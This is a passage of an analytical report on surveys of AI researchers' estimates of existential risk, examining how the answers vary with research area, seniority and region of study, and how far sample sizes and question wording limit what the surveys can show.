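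A more serious problem is that venue is a weak guide to what someone works on. NeurIPS and AAAI both publish papers on vision, robotics, language and statistical theory. The specialist conferences for vision, robotics and language are not among ESPAI's six venues, so the survey did not invite people who publish only at those conferences. The venue comparison is therefore between two broad mixtures of researchers, which could give similar answers even if views differ greatly between topics.

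An older survey did find a large gap between groups. Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One question nearly matched ESPAI's later question about the long-run impact of HLMI, though they defined HLMI less demandingly, as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

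| Group | Answers | Response rate | Mean probability of "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |

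Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" groups (the first two rows) and "technical" ones. But they write that the vast majority of the AGI participants do technical work, so "theoretical" doesn't fit the most worried group. A simpler description is that the more worried groups had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. One of those events was about the impacts and risks of AGI, and people who think AGI is unrealistic seldom attend conferences about it.

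The groups differ in region and seniority as well as topic. One is Greek, and another consists of senior researchers, many of them American. The samples are also so small that if two of the 26 Greek respondents had answered 80% instead of 0%, their group's mean would have doubled from 6% to 12%. Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, wrote back that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire". The survey is useful mainly as an early example of how the average answer can triple or quadruple depending on who is asked.

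Müller and Bostrom also recall a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists about machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. None of them had worked with anything like today's systems, so different experiences with current technology can't be the only reason researchers disagree.

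### Topic

ESPAI asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in for the longest. Grace and colleagues use the answers to project when each respondent's area will reach human-level performance (the median projection was 19 years), but they give no risk estimates by area. They also note that some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), while others are tasks, such as speech recognition. Someone who trains robots with reinforcement learning could reasonably name either the method or the task.

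The most detailed evidence by research topic comes from interviews. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered two arguments for worrying about advanced AI (Gates 2023, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*). The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The instrumental argument is essentially Russell's point about the off switch.

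The table gives the share of researchers in each area who never called the argument valid during the interview. The areas come from their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and one person can appear in several rows.

| Area | People | Did not accept the alignment argument | Did not accept the instrumental argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6 | 67% | 33% |
| Natural language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |
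| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 9 | 50% | 44% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 42% | 42% |
| Robotics | 8 | 38% | 50% |
| Optimisation | 13 | 38% | 46% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related areas | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Inference | 9 | 12% | 22% |

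Resistance to the alignment argument seems to vary by research area. Vision and language researchers resisted it about twice as often as those in reinforcement learning, and hardly anyone in inference (drawing conclusions from data with statistical models) did. Reinforcement learning researchers may find the argument convincing because they write reward functions and often see a system collect the reward without doing what they wanted.

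The groups are too small for these differences to be reliable, though. Vision and reinforcement learning differ by 27 percentage points, but with 19 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 30. Inference and language differ by 46 points, which is more than chance would usually produce between two groups chosen in advance. But this pair was not chosen in advance from the 66 possible pairs of the twelve areas, and at the usual 5% significance level, about three of those pairs would appear to differ even if every area held the same views.

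If outlooks really differed by area, the areas where researchers resisted one argument should also be those where they resisted the other. This was true to some extent. The correlation between the two columns across the 12 areas is 0.55 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in sixteen.

The results also depend on how researchers are sorted into areas. When they were sorted by their online profiles, 35% of those in deep learning did not accept the alignment argument. When they were sorted by their own descriptions in the interview, the figure was 55%, and the group shrank from 25 people to 10. This change moves deep learning from among the more receptive areas to among the least receptive, which is a reason to doubt the ranking of areas.

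The interviews also have weaknesses. One person coded most of the transcripts, without blinding, and anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it, even after raising objections. Gates left AI safety out of the invitations, which should have reduced self-selection by views on it, but also reports that the very low response rate biased the sample. Finally, whether someone accepts an argument is a poor measure of how likely they think the risk is. A person can agree that misaligned systems would be dangerous and still put the chance of extinction at 1%, perhaps because they expect engineers to fix the problem.

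ESPAI has actual risk estimates, and AI Impacts publishes the anonymised answers. Ash Jafari, in *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, used the 2022 answers to compare research areas. Gates sorted respondents' descriptions of their work into categories by hand, very quickly, and Jafari kept only the first speciality when a description included several. Jafari calls this part of the analysis "quite rough". Only 149 people answered the general extinction question that year. If they were spread evenly over ten areas, each area would have about 15 people and a margin of error of 25 points. The error bars on Jafari's graphs show one standard error, about half the usual margin, so the gaps between areas look more certain than they are.

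Gates concluded from these graphs and the interviews that researchers in inference and reinforcement learning tend to be more sympathetic to the risk arguments, while those in vision and optimisation tend to be less interested in alignment. But Gates warns that the analyses by field "were chaotic and should not be trusted". That warning seems right. The conclusion is a reasonable guess about whom to approach about AI safety, which is what Gates wanted to know, but it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding about what researchers in each area believe.

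Jafari's comparison of academia and industry shows how such splits can mislead. Academics were significantly more concerned about existential risk, but industry researchers were significantly more concerned about people being unable to control AI. This is more likely noise than a real difference, because the two questions describe the same outcome and only about 150 people answered each. Grace and colleagues report that in the much larger 2023 round, academics and industry researchers both gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5%.

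### Language researchers and machine learning researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which has the only large sample of researchers from a single research area. In that survey, 36% of respondents found a catastrophe plausible. ESPAI has no exact equivalent of this figure, and any comparison depends heavily on what respondents meant by "plausible".

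Whether the 36% agreement among language researchers suggests less concern than in ESPAI 2023 depends on how probable an outcome must be for them to call it plausible. In ESPAI 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. If language researchers had the same views and a threshold of 10%, about 38% of them would agree with the statement, which is close to the actual 36%. If their threshold were 5%, 58% would agree, and the actual figure would suggest that they are much less worried. Nobody knows which threshold they used, and most of them probably had none in mind.

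The choice of ESPAI round also matters. The metasurvey ran just before the 2022 round, in which 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Against that figure, language researchers look 12 points less worried even at the higher threshold. The same 36% can therefore imply a gap of 2, 12 or 22 points, depending on the ESPAI round and how one word is interpreted. These gaps don't account for the other differences in wording.

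Respondents to the metasurvey could say that a statement was ill-posed or that they weren't informed enough to judge it, and the 36% is a share of those who agreed or disagreed. ESPAI offered neither option, and respondents had to answer the long-run impact question to continue, so even those with no real opinion had to give numbers.

The surveys also sampled different populations. ESPAI invited anyone with a recent paper at its venues, while Michael and colleagues restricted their results to people with at least two papers at computational linguistics venues in three years. Of these respondents, 41% were faculty or senior managers. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members. This regional imbalance probably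 matters less than the wording. Even if researchers in Asia and the Pacific agreed with the statement 20 percentage points more often than everyone else, weighting them by their share of the association's membership would raise the total by less than 4 points.

Many NLP researchers in the metasurvey took powerful AI seriously without thinking a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. On other questions, 58% agreed that understanding the possible development of AGI, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 73% thought automation could plausibly change society this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

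Gates put the same arguments to people from different areas within two months. The interviews suggest that language researchers were more sceptical, since over 80% of those who discussed both arguments rejected at least one, but there were only 11 of them. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT, and the coders put none of the language researchers in the group that expected advanced AI within 50 years. Language models have since changed this area more than almost any other, so its views in early 2022 are an especially poor guide to its views now.

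Metasurvey respondents also guessed their colleagues' opinions, which provides some evidence on the social explanation. On average, they guessed that 37% of colleagues agreed with the catastrophe statement, which was almost exactly right, so as a group they knew that a large minority was worried. They were much less accurate about scaling, guessing on average that 47% of colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem, when only 17% did. Peer pressure may still have influenced respondents' views on catastrophic risk, but a false impression that nearly everyone agreed with them is unlikely to have been the cause.

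### The AI safety field

People who specialise in the risks of advanced AI give much higher estimates of existential risk than other AI researchers. In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The closest question in the 2023 ESPAI, which covered the next 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

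Some of this gap comes from the questions. The summit question didn't mention AI, so answers could include engineered pandemics or nuclear war, although most attendees were probably thinking mainly of AI. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future need not be bad. The two surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they make its size hard to interpret.

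A 2022 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking general experts on existential risk and AI experts the same question, how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median was 4.75% among the general experts and 3% among the AI experts. Only 15 general experts took part, and the uncertainty ranges, 1.9% to 14% and 0.49% to 10%, mostly overlap. The gap between these medians is far smaller than the one between 25% and 5%, but the question was also narrower because it left out disempowerment.

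If safety specialists are several times as worried as other researchers, their expertise may have made them worried, but the same gap could appear if worried researchers were simply more likely to enter the field. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 machine learning researchers are worried about extinction, and that studying safety changes nobody's mind. If one in ten of the worried researchers goes into AI safety, and one in 200 of the others does, the field has 100 worried members and 45 unworried ones. This means 69% of safety researchers are worried, compared with 9% of researchers outside the field.

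People leaving the field would widen the gap further. A researcher who studies the arguments for two years and decides that they fail has little reason to stay, so later surveys of the field will miss people who became less worried as they learned more. Invitations to events add another round of selection. One critic of the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their fit with a particular cluster of ideas. An organiser replied that this was fair for an event about existential risk. That may well be a sensible way to run a conference, but it means that the 25% can't be treated as the view of independent experts.

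Measuring how expertise affects risk estimates would require surveying people before they entered the field and again some years later, including those who had left. Researchers whose employers moved them into safety work would be especially informative, since they didn't choose the topic.

The summit survey is more useful for showing disagreement within the field. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. This spread suggests that ignorance of the main arguments is not the main reason researchers disagree, since everyone in this group has presumably heard them many times.

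One group in Gates's interviews is less affected by selection. The researchers in "near-term safety and related areas" worked on subjects such as privacy, fairness, robustness and making AI decisions understandable, and few of them are likely to have chosen these subjects out of a fear of extinction. Yet only 3 of the 17 (18%) did not accept the alignment argument, compared with 37 of the other 78 interviewees who responded to it (47%). This gap is larger than chance would usually produce, though the category is one of twelve and may include a couple of people who worked on long-term safety. The gap fits the idea that studying the failures of current systems makes the argument more believable. But the alignment argument nearly describes what these researchers already study, so their agreement may have little to do with extinction.

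### What this implies for the five explanations

The evidence on research area slightly favours the familiarity explanation. In the interviews, vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety and among the most likely to reject the arguments, while people in inference and reinforcement learning were more likely than others to have heard of alignment and more receptive to the arguments. A version of the technical explanation also fits this pattern, if some kinds of work make the arguments both easier to come across and easier to believe. Deciding between the two would require comparing vision and reinforcement learning researchers who know the arguments equally well, but 19 people in each area are far too few to divide by familiarity.

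Technical judgement explains less than its supporters might have hoped. Vision researchers split roughly in half over the alignment argument, and nearly a third of reinforcement learning researchers did not accept it. People with the same specialism disagree too much for it to determine most of their views, though it may still influence them. The equal medians in academia and industry don't support the career explanation, since industry researchers would presumably lose more from restrictions on powerful AI, but medians are too coarse to rule out a modest effect. The social explanation is mostly about laboratories and circles of colleagues, and these surveys don't report results at that level.

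Measurement clearly accounts for some of the apparent differences, such as the deep learning difference, which depends on how respondents are sorted. Testing whether measurement accounts for most of them would be fairly easy. The long-run impact question in ESPAI 2023 had 2,704 answers. If most of those respondents also named their area, an area with a tenth of them would have about 270 people and a margin of error of 6 points. A real gap of 10 points between two areas of that size would probably show up.

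## Do senior researchers estimate lower risk?

Researchers who have spent longer in their field seem to give somewhat lower estimates of catastrophic risk. In ESPAI 2023, 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field put the probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Other measures of seniority show smaller differences. The gap between newcomers and veterans is probably wider than this 10-point difference, but seniority is still a very poor predictor of an individual researcher's views.

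### Four measures of seniority

Surveys have measured seniority by years in the field, the year someone started a PhD, citations and job title. These measures usually go together, but not always. Someone who started a physics PhD in 2003 and switched to machine learning in 2018 had 20 years in research by ESPAI 2023, but five in the field. A doctoral student who co-wrote one widely cited paper can have more citations than most professors, and a 30-year-old who runs a team at a start-up may count as a senior manager.

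The choice of measure matters because each explanation of the disagreement concerns a different kind of seniority. If senior researchers answer differently because they remember failed forecasts, years in the field should predict answers best. If they are protecting a reputation, citations or job title should be the best predictor. If the reason is that they trained before the risk literature existed, the best predictor should be the year they started their PhD.

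### The results by seniority in ESPAI 2023

Grace and colleagues break down the answers to the long-run impact question by three of these measures, but not by job title. The table shows the share of each group that gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. The share among all participants was 57.8%.

| Measure | Lowest bar | Middle bar | Highest bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current field | 5 or more: 54.4% | 10 or more: 51.4% | 20 or more: 48.0% |
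| Start of PhD | By 2018: 58.8% | By 2013: 58.5% | By 2003: 54.7% |
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |

On all three measures, the share falls as the seniority threshold rises, by four to six points from the lowest threshold to the highest. These results aren't independent, because many of the people with 20 years in the field will also have early PhDs and many citations.

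The citation figures are the least consistent with the idea that senior researchers worry less than newcomers. Researchers with at least 100 citations were more likely than the average respondent to give an estimate of 5% or more, which suggests that those with fewer than 100 were less likely to. The most-cited group was within two points of the average.

The first two rows of the table cover the same lengths of time, since someone who started a PhD by 2018, 2013 or 2003 had done so at least 5, 10 or 20 years before the survey. The figures based on PhD start date are four to seven points higher than those based on years in the current field. One possible reason is that people who switch fields in mid-career, and so have an early PhD but few years in their current field, worry more than people who stay in one field. The difference could also be due to chance, depending on how many people are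 in each group.

The group with 20 or more years in the field is the only one whose median must be below 5%, but this reflects a small drop in the share who answered 5% or higher, from 51.4% to 48.0%.

### Why the table understates the contrast

Each group in the table includes the more senior groups, so no row shows newcomers on their own. A researcher with 25 years in the field, for example, counts towards the figures for 5, 10 and 20 years and for all participants.

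Comparing veterans with all participants understates the gap between veterans and newcomers, because the overall figure includes the veterans. In a hypothetical sample of 60 newcomers and 40 veterans, if 36 newcomers (60%) and 16 veterans (40%) are worried, the gap between the two groups is 20 points. A table like the one in ESPAI would list "all participants" at 52% and "veterans" at 40%, a gap of only 12 points.

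ESPAI's figures allow a partial correction for this. Respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, so at least half had five years or more. If the figures for the whole sample (57.8%) and for those with five or more years (54.4%) come from the same set of respondents, the share among those with less than five years must be at least 61.2%, since 61.2% and 54.4% average to 57.8%. The gap between them and the 20-year veterans is then at least 13 points.

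Estimating figures for the groups in between requires guessing how many people are in each. The next table is based on the assumption that half of respondents had under 5 years in the field, 30% had 5 to 9, 15% had 10 to 19, and 5% had 20 or more.

| Years in field | Assumed share of respondents | Implied share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 50% | 61% |
| 5 to 9 | 30% | 56% |
| 10 to 19 | 15% | 53% |
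| 20 or more | 5% | 48% |

Only the last percentage comes directly from the survey. Other plausible assumptions would change the middle rows by a point or two, but the percentages would still decline steadily, with no obvious point at which researchers stop worrying.

### How many people are in the groups

Grace and colleagues do not report the group sizes needed to judge whether the decline could be due to chance. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a web page with the same seniority figures, does not give them either. The anonymised answers are public, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for analysing them, so counting respondents in non-overlapping groups should be feasible.

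To check who had responded, the survey team looked up the citations and PhD start years of a random sample of 369 respondents. The four citation groups in a separate analysis of expected dates for HLMI almost certainly come from this sample. They total 229 people. Of all 2,778 respondents, 1,714 (62%) gave usable dates for HLMI, and the same share of 369 is 228. The citation and PhD figures for risk probably come from the sample too.

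If so, the figures for the most senior researchers are very imprecise. Few people in a sample of 369 would have 10,000 citations. The reported 56.3% could be 9 people out of 16, so one different answer would have moved it by six points. If 50 people in the sample had started a PhD by 2003, their figure of 54.7% would have a margin of error of 14 points, and the four-point decline between the earliest PhDs and the rest could easily be due to chance.

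The figures for years in the field may be more reliable. They probably come from a survey question about how long respondents had worked in their area, so they may not depend on the smaller sample. If nearly everyone answered that question and 5% had at least 20 years, that group has about 135 people. The 13-point gap between them and the newcomers then has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if AI Impacts asked only 300 people, the group has about 15, the margin is 26 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

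### Whether seniority had "little effect"

Grace and colleagues conclude that differences in seniority "had little effect" on opinions about extremely bad outcomes. They examined seniority because they worried that busy senior experts might be less likely to take the survey. AI Impacts added the figures to its web page in January 2024 under a question about how participants' seniority affects the results.

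The conclusion is sound for that purpose. If people with 20 or more years in the field made up 10% of respondents instead of an assumed 5%, the overall share giving an estimate of at least 5% would fall by only about half a percentage point. A group this small can differ noticeably from everyone else and still barely affect the total.

Seniority also barely helps predict an individual's answer. Someone who guessed that every respondent gave at least 5% would be right 57.8% of the time. Knowing each person's years in the field would change the guess only for the 20-year veterans. On the same assumption about their number, this would raise the success rate to 58.0%.

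But "little effect" understates the difference between newcomers and veterans. The gap is 13 points, which is easy to miss because the groups are nested. It is also hard to translate into a difference between estimates. Since 5% is a popular answer, a group's share at or above 5% can be lower because some members say 3% instead of 5%, but it can also be lower because they say 0% instead of 20%. Means or full distributions for each group would distinguish these cases, but Grace and colleagues report only the share at or above 5%.

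### Expected dates for HLMI

In ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in expected dates for HLMI by time in the field or by citations. They split respondents into quarters on each measure, from least to most senior. The question had 1,714 answers, but each quarter had only 36 to 65 people, presumably because the team had looked up time in the field and citations only for a small sample.

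The least experienced quarter had 65 people and the most experienced had 59, and groups of that size can reveal only large differences. If the analysis had compared the share of each group that expects HLMI by some date, such as 2047, chance could easily have produced a gap of up to about 18 points. That comparison would miss a real gap of 18 points about half the time, and it would have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap only if the gap were about 25 points. Grace and colleagues compared whole forecasts, which can be more sensitive than a single cut-off, so these figures are a rough guide. If the shares differed by 13 points, about as much as risk estimates seem to differ by seniority, a comparison like this would miss the gap roughly 70% of the time.

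The first ESPAI round gave a similar result. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported on 352 researchers who responded in 2016, and defined seniority as years since starting a PhD. They used a regression to estimate the separate effects of gender, citations, seniority, region and question wording, holding the others constant in each case.

Researchers who were one standard deviation more senior expected HLMI to take about 10% longer, but the 95% range runs from 15% less time to 42% more. For someone who would otherwise have said 40 years, that range is 34 to 57 years. Researchers with more citations expected HLMI about 10% sooner, with a range from 30% sooner to 17% later. Neither result is distinguishable from zero, and the estimates run in opposite directions. The regression found a large difference between regions, so it could detect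 an effect of that size. The 2016 paper did not break down risk estimates by seniority.

These results show that seniority has no large effect on when researchers expect HLMI, but senior and junior researchers' expectations could still differ by several years in either direction.

### Career stage among language researchers

The NLP Community Metasurvey recorded respondents' job titles and the year of their first publication in the field. Faculty and senior managers made up 41% of respondents, PhD students 33%, and junior professionals, including postdocs, 23%. With about 134 senior respondents and 108 PhD students, the survey could detect a gap of about 12 percentage points between the two groups in the share who found a catastrophe plausible.

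Michael and colleagues looked for correlations between respondents' characteristics and their answers to every statement in the survey, and found only weak ones. The strongest was 0.25 in size, between working in industry and disagreeing that private firms have too much influence. None of the ten strongest involved career stage. On the catastrophe statement, they single out women (46% agreed) and members of underrepresented minorities (53% agreed), but no career stage.

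This suggests that career stage has at most a modest effect. The tenth-strongest correlation on the list is 0.19, so a slightly weaker correlation between career stage and agreement with the catastrophe statement would not appear. With 41% of respondents in senior jobs and 36% agreement overall, a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a gap in agreement of roughly 19 points between senior people and everyone else. A 13-point gap, like the one implied by ESPAI, would give a correlation of about 0.13, too weak to make the list. The two surveys are therefore compatible, although the metasurvey does not provide positive evidence of a decline with seniority.

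Seniority was associated with one of the clusters of related opinions that Michael and colleagues identified, which they named "jaded empiricism". It combined the view that most research in the field is of dubious scientific value with the view that work on explaining models is on the wrong track. People with 21 or more publications were more likely to hold it. The cluster accounted for only 4% of the variation in answers, and the catastrophe statement was not among its main components. Long experience may make language researchers more critical of their field without making them more or less worried about its consequences.

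### Ageing, generation and leaving the field

Even if the decline in concern with years in the field is real, it has at least three possible causes. Researchers may become less worried as they gain experience. Those who entered the field in an earlier period may always have been less worried. Or worried researchers may leave the field, making those who remain unrepresentative.

ESPAI 2023 can't separate experience from generation because everyone with 20 years in the field at the time of the survey had started in 2003. These researchers had watched forecasts come and go for two decades, and they had also entered the field about a decade before deep learning succeeded. Either could explain a low estimate. Separating the two would require a survey in another year, when people with 20 years of experience would have a different start date.

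Repeating the survey adds another complication, because opinion across the whole field can change between rounds. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023. Years of experience equal the survey year minus the year someone started, so any two of these determine the third. More data can't fully separate the three effects without an assumption about one of them. A reasonable assumption might be that events such as the launch of ChatGPT shift everyone's views by the same amount. Researchers could then use ESPAI to compare how answers changed between 2016 and 2023 among people who started in 2013 with how they changed across the whole field.

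Surveying the same people twice is better still. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) did this on a small scale, repeating questions from the 2016 survey with some of the same researchers in 2019. The date by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57.

Researchers whom Zhang and colleagues first contacted in 2019 had similar expectations to the 2016 respondents, so the field as a whole doesn't seem to have become more doubtful. If experience itself made people more sceptical, one would expect a shift among people who took the survey twice but not in the field as a whole, which is the pattern here. But the shift was not statistically significant, probably because the group was so small, and people willing to take the same survey twice may not be typical. It was also a shift in expected dates, not in estimates of risk. Comparing repeat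 and new respondents is a good way to study the effect of experience, but this result is weak evidence about whether experience lowers risk estimates.

The decline could occur without anybody changing their mind if worried researchers leave the field at a higher rate than others. For example, if 1,000 researchers start in the same year, 600 of them worried, and 80% of the worried ones and 70% of the others stop publishing over the next 20 years, 120 of each group remain. The worried share falls from 60% to 50%, about as much as in ESPAI. This could affect ESPAI because it invites only people who published at one of its venues in the previous year, so it misses veterans who have retired, moved into management or left to work on AI policy.

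Nobody knows whether worried researchers are more likely to stop publishing. Some may leave because they no longer want to advance the technology, but others may stay to work on making it safe. Unworried researchers also leave, for example to found companies. If the unworried leave faster, the survey understates how much concern declines with experience. Newcomers and veterans may also differ in gender and in where they studied, both of which have some association with views on AI, so part of the decline could reflect who entered the field in each period.

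### Which explanations the decline fits

Three of the five explanations predicted less concern among senior researchers, so a small decline doesn't show which of the three is right, but it is evidence against strong versions of each. Among those with 20 or more years in their field, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher. That share would be far lower if a long career in AI usually made people unable or unwilling to see the danger.

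The evidence for the career explanation is mixed. The share declines most clearly with years in a single field, a reasonable measure of how much someone has invested in it. But among researchers with at least 10,000 citations, who have more reputation at stake than almost anyone, the share is nearly the same as among all participants. This group may consist of only a handful of people, in which case the explanation still lacks its most direct test.

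Memory of failed forecasts could also explain why risk estimates fall with years in the field, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, the risk figures by seniority come from the long-run impact question, and doubts about whether HLMI will arrive should have little influence on those answers. Second, 60% of respondents in 2023 said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half, which suggests that experience in AI has not been mainly disappointing. But many of these respondents had worked in their area for only a few years, and senior researchers may remember things differently.

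Comparing veteran researchers' answers to the long-run and 100-year questions would help show whether any lower risk estimates come from memory of the field's past or pride in it, but ESPAI 2023 has too few respondents for this comparison. If 5% of the 655 people who answered the 100-year question had 20 or more years in the field, the group would include about 33 people, and its margin of error would be 17 points.

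The year researchers started their PhD seems to predict concern worse than the other measures do, though it should predict it best if what mattered was having trained before the risk literature existed. The shares for people who started by 2018 and by 2013 differ by only 0.3 points, although the first group includes the second, which hides some of any difference between them. The share is a few points lower among those who started by 2003, most of whom would have finished their training well before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, but that group is probably too small to show much. Many veterans may have caught up on the arguments since.

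Under the social explanation, seniority should make little difference, and the survey results are close to that. Measurement may account for some of the decline they do show, because its size depends on how one defines a senior researcher. Risk estimates decline with seniority on all three measures in ESPAI, but these measures rely on the same respondents and the same question, and no other survey has confirmed the decline.

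## Do estimates differ by country or region?

In ESPAI 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median estimate of extinction risk than those who had studied in North America or Europe, but they were also more optimistic about AI's overall effect. The difference in risk estimates may be small, since a few answers can double a median. The evidence for a difference in timing is better, because the Asian group expected HLMI significantly sooner than the North American group in all three ESPAI rounds with known results.

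### What "region" means

ESPAI groups respondents by where they took their undergraduate degree, not by residence or citizenship. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues used this as a proxy for country of origin and noted that many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working outside Asia. A researcher with a first degree from Beijing who works in California counts as Asian, while a Chinese citizen with a first degree from Toronto counts as North American. The results therefore can't show what researchers in Asia think. "Asia" also combines countries with very different languages, politics and AI industries.

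The NLP Community Metasurvey recorded respondents' location instead. A researcher who moved from Beijing to California would be counted as Asian in the other survey and American in this one, so a regional gap could appear in one survey and not the other even if both are accurate.

### The regional results in ESPAI 2023

The table shows the medians that Grace and colleagues report by region. The first row comes from the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, and the other rows come from the long-run impact question.

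| Outcome | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |
| HLMI: extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| HLMI: on balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| HLMI: neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| HLMI: on balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| HLMI: extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Regional groups are much larger than the groups by seniority or research topic. The analysis of expected dates for HLMI included 624 people who had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere, who together made up 94% of everyone who gave usable dates. Grace and colleagues don't give the group sizes for the extinction questions, but respondents were randomly assigned different versions of the questions, so the proportions should be similar. Of the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question, about 480 would then come from the Asian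 group, 385 from the European group and 320 from the North American group.

They also give only one extinction median per region and don't specify whether it comes from one of the three versions of the question or from all of them combined. This matters because the median among all respondents was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the other two.

### How a tiny shift can double a median

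Because answers bunch at round numbers, a very small change of opinion can move a median between 5% and 10%. An Asian median of 10% against 5% elsewhere therefore need not mean twice as much concern. Suppose that two groups of 101 people answer as follows.

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 people | 20 people |
| 5% | 31 people | 30 people |
| 10% | 50 people | 51 people |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** |
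| **Mean** | **6.68%** | **6.73%** |

The median is the 51st answer from the bottom. If one person changes their answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by 0.05 percentage points.

The real regional gap is probably larger than this, and the published figures allow a rough lower limit. The calculation assumes that the regional medians come from the general extinction question, on which 47% of all respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The Asian group's median of 10% means that at least half of that group gave 10% or more. Since the group makes up about 39% of respondents, at most about 45% of the others can have given 10% or more. The gap between the two groups' shares is then at least 5 percentage points.

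Chance could produce a gap of up to about 6 points between groups of this size, so it could explain the smallest gap that fits the medians. If the medians instead combine all three extinction questions, the smallest gap is about 6 points and the margin of error is only 4, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The gap could also be much larger, since the reported medians are consistent with 60% of the Asian group and 39% of everyone else giving at least 10%. The Asian group is therefore probably somewhat more worried on the extinction questions, but the difference could be barely noticeable or large.

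### Why higher risk estimates can go with optimism

When asked about the long-run impact of AI, one researcher can give higher probabilities than another to both a disastrous outcome and a good one.

| Outcome | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 30% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | 30% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 25% |
| Extremely bad | 10% | 5% |

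The first researcher gives an extremely bad outcome twice the probability that the second does, but also gives good outcomes 60% instead of 40%. The first expects AI to matter a great deal, probably for the better, while the second expects more disappointments and fewer extremes. The first would seem more pessimistic in a survey that asked only about extinction, but the second would seem more pessimistic in one that asked only whether AI would be good or bad on balance.

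The Asian group gave more probability to good outcomes and less to "on balance bad" than other respondents did, but its median for "extremely bad" was the same 5%. The group could still be more worried about extremely bad outcomes. Of all respondents, 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than 5%, about 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The median falls well inside the middle range, so nearly half of the Asian group could have given at least 10% without moving its median from 5%. A difference large enough to double the median on the extinction questions could easily leave this one unchanged.

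The wording may also contribute. Someone who imagines machines running the world and keeping people safe and prosperous could give "disempowerment" a high probability without calling it extremely bad. It is unclear whether this reading is more common among people who studied in Asia.

The evidence of greater optimism also has weaknesses. Medians of 10% and 15% can be as misleading as medians of 5% and 10%, and respondents who assign more probability to good outcomes have less left for bad ones. When Grace and colleagues checked for links between demographic traits and beliefs about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), they described a regional difference in when respondents expected HLMI, but not in how good or bad they expected its overall outcome to be.

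### A larger and older gap in expected dates

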